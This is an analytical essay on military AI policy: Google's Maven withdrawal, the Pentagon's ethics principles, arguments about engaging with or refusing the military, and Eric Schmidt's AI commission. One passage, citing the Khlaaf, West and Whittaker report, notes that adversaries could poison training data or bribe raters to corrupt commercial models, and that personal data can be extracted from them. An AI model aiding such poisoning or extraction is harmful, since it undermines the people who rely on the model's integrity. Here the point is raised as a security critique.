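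On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI work. A week later, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) ruled out follow-on contracts for Maven but said Google would complete the existing one. She also conceded that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology.

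A similar protest would be harder to organise now. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that Google learned from the episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. An open letter against military uses of Google's AI had gathered about a thousand signatures by May 2026, roughly a quarter of the 2018 total.

### The wording of Google's AI Principles

In its *AI Principles*, published on 7 June 2018, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also excluded surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms and technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would not pursue technology likely to cause overall harm unless it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed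 the risks.

This was much less than the staff had asked for. Google could have argued that its principles permitted Maven, because the software's principal purpose was to find vehicles in video. The principles covered AI but not ordinary cloud computing. Greene listed cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare among the work Google would keep doing for government. Google's own staff judged whether a project complied, and the company warned in the document that the list of exclusions "may evolve". It removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, a change that Human Rights Watch (2025) called deeply concerning.

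While the principles lasted, they did lead Google to give up a chance at military business. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may have had little chance of winning.

### Who did the work next

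Google stopped supplying AI to Maven but went on renting out computers for it. Shortly before the Maven contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in an email that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. The email, obtained by The Intercept (2019), did not name the company. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, and Google had worked with the Pentagon on the handover.

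Later in March The Intercept (2019) linked the project to Anduril, a young defence company. No single company took over from Google, although by December press reports were naming Palantir as its successor. ECS Federal, which had brought Google in, remained the main support contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. By March 2026 at least 32 companies were working on Maven.

There is little sign that Google's exit delayed the Pentagon much. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that analysts were already using Maven software against Islamic State in December 2017. Google's product was not due for user testing until half a year later. Maven started with $70 million. The Pentagon added $100 million a month after news of Google's role broke, and the project received $221 million in fiscal year 2020. Google also gave nine months' notice, which is plenty of time to find another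 supplier of image recognition.

Google's withdrawal may still have delayed Maven. In the first large live-fire exercise with Maven, in 2020, software found a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target and a rocket launcher fired, a process that took 743 minutes. Google's engineers might have made it faster, but much of that time may have gone to connecting military systems that had never exchanged data. By 2024 the corps that ran the exercise had cut the time to less than a minute without Google's engineers.

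Since Google left, Maven has changed in the direction that the employees who wrote to Pichai predicted. In Palantir's Maven Smart System, operators can approve targets, rank them and send them directly to weapons. One senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. US forces used it to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and used it again in the 2026 war with Iran.

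Palantir's earnings from Maven have also grown. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven Smart System contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029. The new ceiling is almost 90 times Google's share of the 2017 deal, though it covers a far larger system and a longer period. NATO bought its own version in 2025. By March 2026, nearly 25,000 US personnel were using Maven. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered its move to the Pentagon's central AI office and put the Army in charge of future contracts with Palantir.

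Google's withdrawal may have removed a supplier that would have resisted Maven's move from intelligence analysis into targeting, or one that would have gone along with it. Google used the phrase "non-offensive uses only" in a statement to reporters, which suggests it wanted to keep Maven to intelligence analysis. But a real limit would have needed a contract clause that survived each renewal, and in 2017 Google's sales staff were looking forward to more Pentagon business.

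On replaceability, Maven is strong evidence that refusal had little effect. Google was supplying a skill that many companies and universities had, partly through software that anyone could download. As Gizmodo pointed out, the military could have kept using that software without Google's help. Willing suppliers were not scarce either. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI companies, interviewed some of them, and found that the industry regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its slow and complicated purchasing. Maven is weaker evidence about today's language models, because a company with one of only three or four models good enough for a task would be harder to replace.

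### Microsoft and Amazon stay in

Google's largest competitors used the dispute to declare their support for military work. Amazon's Jeff Bezos said in October 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Amazon's cloud division already ran some Maven workloads, according to one of the leaked Google emails, so the company had little to explain to its customers.

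Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a fuller answer in a blog post later that month. He wrote that Microsoft would sell its technology to the US military because the people who defend the country should have the best available. He acknowledged that AI raised new ethical questions, including about autonomous weapons, and said Microsoft would speak up about them as a corporate citizen. He argued that leaving the market would reduce the company's chance to influence that debate. Employees who objected could ask to move to other work.

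This is an early version of the case for engagement. Smith promised that Microsoft would take part in the debate, but he did not list uses it would refuse. In February 2019 a group of employees demanded that the company cancel a $480 million Army contract for augmented-reality headsets meant to make soldiers more lethal. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. That October Microsoft won the JEDI contract, which Google had stopped pursuing. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, and the following year divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

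### The Board's five principles

Google's withdrawal may have had its largest effect on policy. In the summer of 2018, within weeks of Greene's announcement, the Defense Innovation Board began work on ethical principles for military AI. The Pentagon wanted to reassure the engineers it hoped to recruit, and the timing suggests that the revolt added some urgency. After 15 months of consultation the Board approved five principles on 31 October 2019:

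- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain accountable for how AI is developed and used.
- Equitable: the department avoids unintended bias that could harm people.
- Traceable: experts can understand and audit the methods, data and design.
- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety and security for that use.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can shut it down if it misbehaves.

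Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the Board's principles in February 2020 with some changes. The Board had wanted a way to shut down systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but Esper's version mentions only unintended behaviour. The first principle borrowed the idea of appropriate judgment from the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons and added little to it. The others went further, and they also applied to all military AI, including the decision-support software that the directive leaves out.

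These principles were new to the military, and the record clearly connects them to a board of technology executives and other outsiders. It is less certain whether they changed any system. They carried no penalties, and their effect depended on the offices that turned them into tests and paperwork. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center did this first, under Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had previously directed Maven. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and published a plan for putting the principles into practice. Officials there held back some AI projects over safety and reliability, which suggests that the principles could occasionally constrain the military's use of AI.

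That restraint had ended by 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board, and in his new AI strategy he told the department to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office still exists, but Feinberg's order also put it in charge of Maven, so the office responsible for checking military AI now runs the best-known example of it. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click" when he demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in 2026.

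The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires the AI in such weapons to be consistent with the principles, at least until the update that Trump ordered.

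## The arguments for working with the military and for refusing

Google's exit from Maven set off an argument about whether people who worry about AI should work with armed forces at all. Supporters of engagement mostly agree that military AI is dangerous, and they see the danger as a reason to take part. Their case needs four premises:

1. Armed forces will adopt AI whether or not any one person or company helps.
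2. People who take part can change the design and testing of systems, and the terms of use.
3. They will change them for the better.
4. The improvement outweighs any extra speed or public acceptance that their involvement brings.

### The case for engagement

Much evidence suggests that armed forces will adopt AI anyway. The US Defense Department has allocated at least $75 billion to AI programmes since 2016, not counting secret ones, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. In Knight's *Why AI researchers shouldn’t turn their backs on the military* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said American officials sincerely wanted people to stay responsible for lethal force but had also acknowledged that they might have to build autonomous weapons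 if other countries did. An editor's note to Gordon's *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) reports that fully autonomous Russian drones killed three people in an attack in July.

Even if the military would get AI anyway, a company's refusal could affect when that happens and how good the AI is. The Pentagon's budget shows what it wants, but money can't quickly buy a model that only a few companies know how to make. The belief that military AI will be built anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. American companies point to China and Russia, companies there can point to America, and each side's preparations seem to prove the other right.

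Scharre's career is good evidence that insiders can change the rules. According to TIME, he led the Pentagon working group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapons. In 2018 he urged AI researchers to go beyond signing pledges by explaining their worries to policymakers and officers and helping them understand the technology's limits. A researcher could follow all of this advice and still turn down every military contract.

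Brendan McCord, a Defense Department adviser who had worked on Maven, went further. He told an MIT Technology Review conference that "constructive engagement" was necessary to avoid bad decisions, and that collaborations like Google's should continue. Josh Marcuse, who ran the Defense Innovation Board's staff, also said the engineers who objected should help to put ethics and safety first, according to MeriTalk. But Scharre was an official with the authority to draft a rule. An engineer at a supplier can improve the product but has much less say over how officers use it.

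Robert Work, who had launched Maven, said Google's withdrawal could put both soldiers and civilians in more danger. Sharif Calfee, a US Navy officer, described Maven as an effort to reduce civilian casualties in *Bridging Tech-Military AI Divides in an Era of Tech Ethics* (2019), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Software that helps an analyst notice a family in a courtyard may well save that family, but it also helps the analyst find more targets to bomb, and Maven did move into targeting.

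A less familiar objection is that AI companies might bring lower safety standards than the military already has. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. Safety engineers traditionally start with a level of risk that society will accept, then check a system against it for a defined use. Khlaaf and West say AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but dropped that discipline, which they call "safety revisionism". If so, a well-meaning AI executive could weaken the Pentagon's testing. They are persuasive about the vocabulary, but showing that the change had made a weapon more dangerous would require a system that failed the old kind of test and entered service after passing the new kind.

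Supporters of engagement have said least about the last premise. They describe how experts could improve a system, but seldom compare the improvement with how much more the military might use the system.

### Karp's duty to serve

One argument for working with the military rests on duty rather than safety. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Zamiska write that Silicon Valley has a "moral debt" to the United States for allowing it to flourish, and that its engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Palantir posted the 22-point summary of their book in April 2026, and it drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

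Karp also gave a more practical warning in March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, when he said that companies that expected to eliminate white-collar jobs and also let down the military were inviting nationalisation (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). Someone who cares only about keeping AI companies in private hands could accept this argument.

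The duty he describes is plausible in outline, because companies do benefit from courts, universities and protection that other people pay for. But a company could repay that debt in several ways, such as paying taxes, selling logistics software, or warning the Pentagon that a product will fail in combat. Palantir's military work also differs from most repayment, which leaves the debtor poorer, because the Pentagon pays the company for it.

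Many of the engineers aren't American. In *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, Ignatius describes one who wasn't reassured when told that the Constitution would prevent excesses, because he wasn't a US citizen. Even for citizens, a duty to help defend the country doesn't determine which uses of their technology they should allow. Karp's argument would settle that only if they had a duty to supply whatever the government asks for, but even soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders.

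### Making war easier to accept

The main argument against working with the military is that respected insiders make military AI more acceptable without making it safe. The best-known similar argument is in *Humane* (2021), a book about American war in general by the Yale historian and law professor Samuel Moyn. According to The New Republic, Moyn traces a long dispute between people who wanted to make war less cruel and people who feared that more palatable wars would go on for ever. The Nation's *The Problem With Making War “Humane”* names Leo Tolstoy, Jane Addams and Bertha von Suttner among the doubters in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Moyn thinks events after 2001 partly proved the doubters right, because lawyers and activists constrained how the United States fought, the public found less to object to, and the fighting spread and continued.

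Just Security's *Many Problems with Forever War* describes his comparison of this to campaigns for humane slaughterhouses. Gentler treatment of the animals may have made it easier for people to keep eating meat. Similarly, a company that sells an AI model with two or three well-publicised limits might reassure senators and its own staff about every use those limits allow.

Khlaaf makes almost this charge about the companies' "red lines". She argues that the public debate over which uses Anthropic and OpenAI would refuse has distracted people from how unreliable language models are in any kind of targeting. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raised a related worry about Maven in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), which distinguishes how accurately a weapon hits a chosen point from how accurately anyone has identified the person there as a legitimate target. Better software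 can make a weapon more precise while giving people false confidence that they have identified the right target.

Moyn claims less than some of his readers do. In Review of Democracy's *Samuel Moyn on the US’ Attempt to Humanise its Imperial Burden* (2021), he said that humane war is "a good and noble" cause that may entrench war in some cases and not in others. In an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, he called entrenchment a risk and said that a society could pursue humane conduct and peace together. The reply in Just Security concludes that being too humane isn't one of forever war's problems. Other causes would explain the length of America's wars after 2001, including a broad authorisation from Congress and a volunteer army that left most families untouched.

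To legitimize military AI, technology leaders must also persuade people who would otherwise object. Google executives' reassurances did not stop thousands of employees from protesting. Reassurance may work better on people who know less about the technology, and surveys and experiments can test this.

### Capture by the customer

Insiders may also change to keep their positions. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, saw this happen and called it the "domestication of dissenters" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to doubt the war, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues felt that they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued.

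Thomson also describes an "effectiveness" trap. An official stays silent on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one, and when that one comes the same reasoning applies. The White House used its doubters to calm other doubters, because they were good at it. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had serious misgivings about the war, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations for it. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

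An AI company has more to lose than Ball did, because each year it may hire more staff with security clearances, build more products for classified networks and come to rely on the revenue. Influence can also run from the industry to the military. The political theorist Elke Schwarz has argued that venture capitalists bring their preference for speed and scale into defence, and that this changes what armed forces come to regard as normal. In that case, the military does not need to change the supplier's aims, because the supplier already shares those of the most eager generals.

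Thomson concedes that the war might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Every claim of quiet influence is hard to check in this way, because outsiders can't tell whether an insider moderated a policy or had no real effect, and the insiders may not know either. With a company, outsiders can at least compare the limits it publishes in one year with those it publishes a few years later. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, describes a complete ban on military use in 2021 that gave way to vaguer wording in 2024. That shift is consistent with capture, but also with a sincere change of mind.

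### Added capability

A supplier can do harm by making an armed force better at finding and killing people, even if the supplier's limits hold and it changes nobody's opinion. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) develop this argument for commercial AI models in *Mind the Gap*. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had helped to organise the protests at Google. *Mind the Gap* argues that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI.

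Khlaaf and colleagues are concerned first that personal information in training data could help an army identify and locate people. Companies train large models partly on such information, which they scrape from the web or get from brokers. The researchers know of no reliable way to remove it from a trained model, and attackers can sometimes extract it just by studying the model's answers. The researchers cite Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, used in Gaza, as a precedent for turning personal data into targets, but note that neither is a large commercial model.

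They also think these models weaken the forces that buy them. An enemy could plant false material on websites that a company later uses for training, or bribe one of the many contractors who rate a model's answers. Military engineers normally trace every component to its source, which is hard when the training data comes from a large part of the internet. The Navy's chief information officer advised against operational use of commercial models because of their security flaws. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may have to keep their AI entirely separate from such models.

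These flaws are partly an argument for working with the military, because the people best able to find them often work for the companies. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that separate military models would still make mistakes and leak data. Extra capability is a drawback only to someone who expects the armed force in question to use it badly. A Ukrainian officer would see it as the reason to use AI, and people who think American strength deters wars would count it as a benefit. Testing a model can't settle this disagreement, because it is about armies and foreign policy.

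Khlaaf's objection to a distinction Anthropic relies on is harder to answer. The company has said its models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. She replies that they must then also be too unreliable for decision-support systems, since people tend to accept what a computer suggests. Her objection is stronger when people have less time to check the suggestion. An officer who decides on 80 targets an hour, as one estimated he could with Maven, has 45 seconds for each. An analyst with a day and two independent sources has a real chance of catching a mistake.

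This objection will weaken somewhat as models become more accurate. Khlaaf says that they are often right only about half the time, but such a general figure is weak evidence of how well a current model performs a particular military task. The worry about legitimation will grow as accuracy improves, because people will more readily accept a system that seldom makes mistakes.

### George the chemist

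Some people would refuse military work even if they knew that refusing changed nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this attitude through the case of George, who has just finished his doctorate in chemistry (Williams, *Against Utilitarianism*). George is in poor health and has small children, and the strain of his wife's having to work is hurting the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

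A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences for everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, an idea Williams calls negative responsibility. George would also have to treat his deepest commitment as one preference among millions and set it aside whenever doing so would increase total welfare. Williams thinks a person can't live like that and keep his integrity, by which he means holding to the projects that make his life his own.

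The complicity argument against military AI has this structure. Google employees said roughly what George might say when they wrote that a company could not outsource moral responsibility.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) notes that Williams's argument is limited, because he claims only that the utilitarian answer misses why the choice is hard, not that it must be wrong. A utilitarian can also ask George whether his commitment is worth having, and it's hard to answer without mentioning the people chemical weapons kill. If an engineer refuses military work and his replacement writes worse software, civilians under bombardment have little reason to care about the engineer's integrity.

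The case also fits AI companies less well than it seems to. George does good by working half-heartedly, so the army gets a poor chemist, whereas the Pentagon buys from leading AI companies because their products are better than the alternatives. If a company's work is excellent, "someone worse would do it" may be a reason to refuse, because the replacement would add less capability. It is a reason to accept only if the company's advantage in preventing harm is larger than its advantage in everything else.

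### Exit, voice and replaceability

Both sides draw on ideas from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is a clear signal and hard to ignore, but it explains little. People who stay can explain exactly what is wrong, though the organisation can easily disregard them. Exit can also weaken voice if the most critical members leave first, because those who remain may complain less.

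Hirschman observed that some organisations are unusually hard to leave because their failures still affect people who quit. An official who resigns over a war, unlike a customer who gives up on a bad car, still has to live with the problem, because his country is still fighting. He may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and the worse things become, the more he feels he is needed. Drawing on Thomson's account of Vietnam, Hirschman added that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so his colleagues learn to discount him. The safety-minded leader of an AI company could end up in the same position, always seeing the technology's growing danger as a reason to stay.

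Supporters' claim that a rival would do the work anyway weakens their claim that a company can win limits by taking part. If a rival would readily do the same work, a company adds little harm by joining, but it also has little bargaining power, because the Pentagon can drop it as soon as it insists on a limit. Maven's easy transfer to other suppliers suggests that Google had little such power in 2018. If nobody else can do the work, the company can demand a lot, but it can no longer say that the work would have happened without it.

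A replaceable insider may still do some good by designing things well. An engineer doesn't need leverage to make a map display show nearby schools, because officers are unlikely to fight to have the schools removed from it. The insider needs leverage when safety requires the customer to give something up, such as speed or the ability to strike a kind of target.

Companies can also make one another replaceable. Suppose only four companies could supply the military with a suitable model, and each would prefer that none did. Each can truthfully say that another would sell if it refused, so all four may end up selling. If all four refused, however, the military would not get a suitable model.

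### When a threat to leave helps

An insider has more influence if officials believe it might leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier asks the military to ban one use of its model. The ban would cost the military $20 million in inconvenience, and replacing the supplier would cost $100 million in delays and retraining. If officials are certain that the supplier will stay, they save $20 million by refusing. If they see a 30% chance that it will leave if they refuse, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million. Accepting the ban is cheaper whenever they put that chance above 20%.

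The supplier's threat to leave works only if the officials believe it. Game theorists call a threat credible when carrying it out would be in the interest of whoever makes it. If the contract is worth $50 million to the supplier even without the ban, and leaving brings in nothing, the officials can work out that the supplier will stay. But if staying without the ban would cause engineers to quit, at a cost of $70 million, the supplier would do better to leave, and the officials would know it. Staff who are willing to resign can therefore strengthen an executive's bargaining position, even when he would prefer them to be quiet.

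This example leaves out how the customer might respond. Officials may see a supplier's refusal as a challenge to their authority, and worry that giving way now will make later disagreements harder. Shoker suggests this may be one reason the Pentagon fought Anthropic over limits that she thought were close to existing policy. Officials can also make the consequences of leaving worse for a supplier, as they did by excluding Anthropic in 2026.

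A company that carries out its threat to leave can no longer use that threat to influence the military. Others may still gain influence, as the Defense Innovation Board probably did after the revolt at Google. The Washington Post (2019) described the Board's work on AI principles as an effort to win over suspicious software engineers. If every supplier had been willing, the military would have had less reason to listen to its advisers.

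### The break-even point

Making a military system safer reduces total harm only if the improvement outweighs any extra use. Suppose an adviser's changes cut the civilian harm from each use of a system by 30%, and use then rises by 50% because the system is faster and more people trust it. Total harm is then 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times the old level, a 5% increase, even though each use is safer.

If harm per use falls by a fraction *r* and use rises by a fraction *g*, total harm becomes (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) times what it was. It stays the same when *g* = *r*/(1 − *r*).

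| Cut in harm per use | Rise in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

It therefore takes much more extra use to cancel a very large improvement than a small one. The same calculation applies to Moyn's worry about long wars. If better conduct cuts each year's harm by 30%, a war lasting a little over fourteen years does as much total harm as a ten-year war without that improvement.

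Measuring the effect of taking part means comparing total harm with what it would have been if the adviser had refused, rather than with its level before the adviser arrived. Suppose a less careful supplier would have stepped in, cut harm per use by only 10% and produced the same 50% rise in use. Total harm would have been 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times the old level. The careful adviser's figure of 1.05 is 22% lower. In that case, a critic who says harm rose after the adviser joined and an adviser who says joining reduced it are both right.

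The rival might not have stepped in, in which case harm would have stayed at 1. With these numbers, taking part is the better choice if the chance of replacement is more than one in seven, or about 14%. This low threshold helps explain why the replaceability argument appeals so much to people who want to engage. But a less careful supplier may also have a worse product or reputation. If its software had raised use by only 10%, total harm would have been 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, and the careful adviser would have done better to stay away.

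The military might also keep the software but drop the adviser's safeguards. Harm per use would then return to its old level while use stayed 50% higher, for a total of 1.5. If the less careful supplier was certain to step in, and its smaller improvement would have lasted, taking part is still better as long as the chance of losing the safeguards is below two-thirds. If there was only an even chance of a replacement, the chance of losing them has to be below 28%. People who worry about capture are in effect arguing that this chance is high.

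The result changes again if AI-assisted strikes replace something worse. Suppose 100 strikes each do one unit of harm, and with the new software there are 150 strikes at 0.7 units each, or 105 units in all. If the 50 extra strikes replaced 50 artillery barrages on towns, each of which would have done two units of harm, the old total was 200 units and the software cut it by almost half. Just three such replacements would be enough for the software to reduce total harm. Whether an extra strike replaces a barrage or adds another attack depends on how commanders behave, and a supplier usually has no way to find out.

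These sums include only harm to civilians from ordinary use. They leave out soldiers' lives, the outcome of the war and any change in the risk of escalation. A small rise in the chance of nuclear war could outweigh everything in the table.

### Who should set the limits

Even an insider who reduces harm may have no right to decide how much harm is acceptable. According to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), a central question in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on AI in war.

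Khlaaf and West take their answer from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. Starr thought Truman was right to use the atomic bomb, but he held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring a risk. Elected representatives and regulators, who have to take account of what the public values, then decide how much of it to accept. Starr considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.

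This standard counts against executives who sit on defence boards, especially if they also invest in the industry. Common Dreams published a similar argument that people who stand to profit from military AI should not have the most influence over its rules. An adviser can reply that officials remain free to reject the advice. That is a fair answer when officials have other experts to consult, but a weaker one when most of the experts work for companies that want the contract.

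Executives who refuse face the same objection. A company that bars certain uses puts its own judgment in place of the government's. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, points out an irony in Anthropic's position. The company had helped argue that advanced AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear technology, and the US government then used that reasoning to say that no private company should control it. Shoker, who does not defend the Pentagon's position, writes that "democracy can't survive on the goodwill of CEOs". She adds that companies keep their usage policies vague to preserve their leaders' options, which leaves voters unable to judge even what that goodwill amounts to.

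However, a company that declines to sell something isn't normally governing. The government can buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask the legislature for the power to compel the sale. The democratic objection becomes serious when the armed forces already depend on the product and have no substitute. The company also has the most leverage then, so its limits are hardest to justify democratically when they are most effective.

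The claim that elected governments should decide also doesn't specify which part of the government should do so. A defence secretary who wants to use a model for anything lawful relies on his own department's reading of the law. Shoker recalls the Bush administration's memos permitting torture and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of deaths from drone strikes. Both came from elected governments, but Congress hadn't voted for either of them.

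Starr also assumed that the society accepting a risk would bear it, as a town does when it lives beside a nuclear power station. That assumption doesn't hold in war, because the civilians most at risk from American targeting software live in other countries and don't vote for Congress or the president. International humanitarian law protects them to some extent, but they also didn't elect any company that refuses a military use of its software on their behalf.

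Congress could remove part of the problem by writing limits into law. These limits would bind every supplier, including those with no scruples, and would last longer than a contract or a chief executive's tenure. In its June 2026 draft, the Senate committee tried to do this for autonomous weapons.

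## Eric Schmidt as government adviser, funder and drone maker, 2016–2026

Eric Schmidt has had a better chance than almost anyone to get limits on military AI into American law. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise it and the president, and Congress enacted many of its recommendations. He later paid for a think tank to continue the work, and he started a company that now sells drones to Ukraine and the Pentagon. The commission described in some detail how a responsible country should build and use autonomous weapons, which provides a standard for judging his company's products.

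### From the Board to the commission

When Schmidt became chairman of the Defense Innovation Board in 2016, he complained mainly that the Pentagon was bad at software. That July he told General Raymond Thomas, the head of Special Operations Command, that if he got into the general's tent for a day, he could solve most of the general's problems. Thomas later told The New York Times that he had been tempted to throw Schmidt out of the car.

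Members of the Board also visited the American air operations centre in Qatar, where they found staff planning refuelling flights on a whiteboard. Within months a small software team had replaced the whiteboard with an app, and the Air Force needed fewer tanker flights. This shows that an adviser who knows the technology can bring about practical changes. But the app had nothing to do with restraint, which the Board addressed in the ethical principles it issued three years later, and if anything it made an air campaign slightly cheaper to run.

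NSCAI had 15 members, and companies that hoped to sell AI to the government were well represented. The members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and senior AI specialists from Microsoft and Google. Robert Work, who had launched Project Maven, was vice-chairman. Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown centre started with Moskovitz's money, was also a member. He had worried about extreme risks from technology for years.

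In their final report, published in March 2021 and more than 700 pages long, the commissioners mainly urged the United States to move faster on AI. According to NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, the country "must act now to field AI systems" and spend far more on AI. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which Defense One (2021) described as an overhaul covering everything from digital literacy to new ways of fighting. They proposed raising the Pentagon's spending on AI research to $8 billion a year by 2025, and civilian spending to $32 billion a year by 2026.

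### Against a ban, with conditions

In its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI judged that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided a person authorises their use, and that existing Pentagon procedures are good enough to ensure this. It saw little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures. The commission therefore did not support a global ban.

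It gave several reasons for opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. States had been discussing such weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Even with a definition, nobody could check compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside foreign weapons, and no government would allow that. Promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that keep their word. If allies joined and the United States did not, American and allied forces would also find it harder to fight together.

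Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because these weapons have no equivalent of the detectable tests on which Fermi and Rabi's pledge relied. A drone that chooses its own targets looks much like one with a pilot, and a software update can turn one into the other. The commissioners left room for later limits on particular technologies if someone found a way to verify them, and they asked the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to look for one.

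NSCAI opposed requiring a person to approve every step of an attack. It argued that once somebody has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can carry out the remaining steps by itself and that person is still accountable. A weapon that spends a long time in a city needs more frequent authorisation than one that spends the same time underwater, because a city changes quickly and is full of people. Requiring approval at every step might backfire by driving commanders to use cruder, unguided weapons.

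These conditions are sensible, and the advice about cities goes further than the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the conditions contain no numbers, and the commission had no power to enforce them.

Critics objected at once. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a ban, told the BBC that the report was shocking and frightening. The Next Web (2021) pointed out that Work had earlier called exploring AI weapons a "moral imperative". The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's confidence with warnings from human rights and arms control groups that nobody could trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the law.

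An article in Just Security criticised the commissioners for treating the risks of autonomous weapons mainly as a danger to relations between states. The commissioners admitted that these weapons might fail, interact in unexpected ways and leave less time to calm a crisis. The same unpredictability endangers civilians, because someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. If a weapon is unpredictable enough to start a war by accident, it also seems too unpredictable to use near civilians.

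The second judgment has held up worst. The commission based its confidence on the Pentagon's testing rules, its commitment to minimising civilian casualties, and the military lawyers who advise commanders, all of which a defence secretary can weaken without a change in the law. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and the Pentagon's testing office has since faced the threat of deep cuts. The commissioners could have asked Congress to write the existing procedures into law, but instead told it that the procedures worked.

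### Human control of nuclear launch

The commission's best claim to have reduced a military risk rests on its advice about nuclear weapons. It recommended that the United States declare publicly that only people can authorise their use, include this in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, and press Russia and China to say the same.

Much of this happened. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That promise is broader than the commission's wording because it covers the information a president receives as well as the order. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When the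 commission wrote its report, Chinese representatives in unofficial talks had been hesitant about such a commitment. Russia was not part of the statement.

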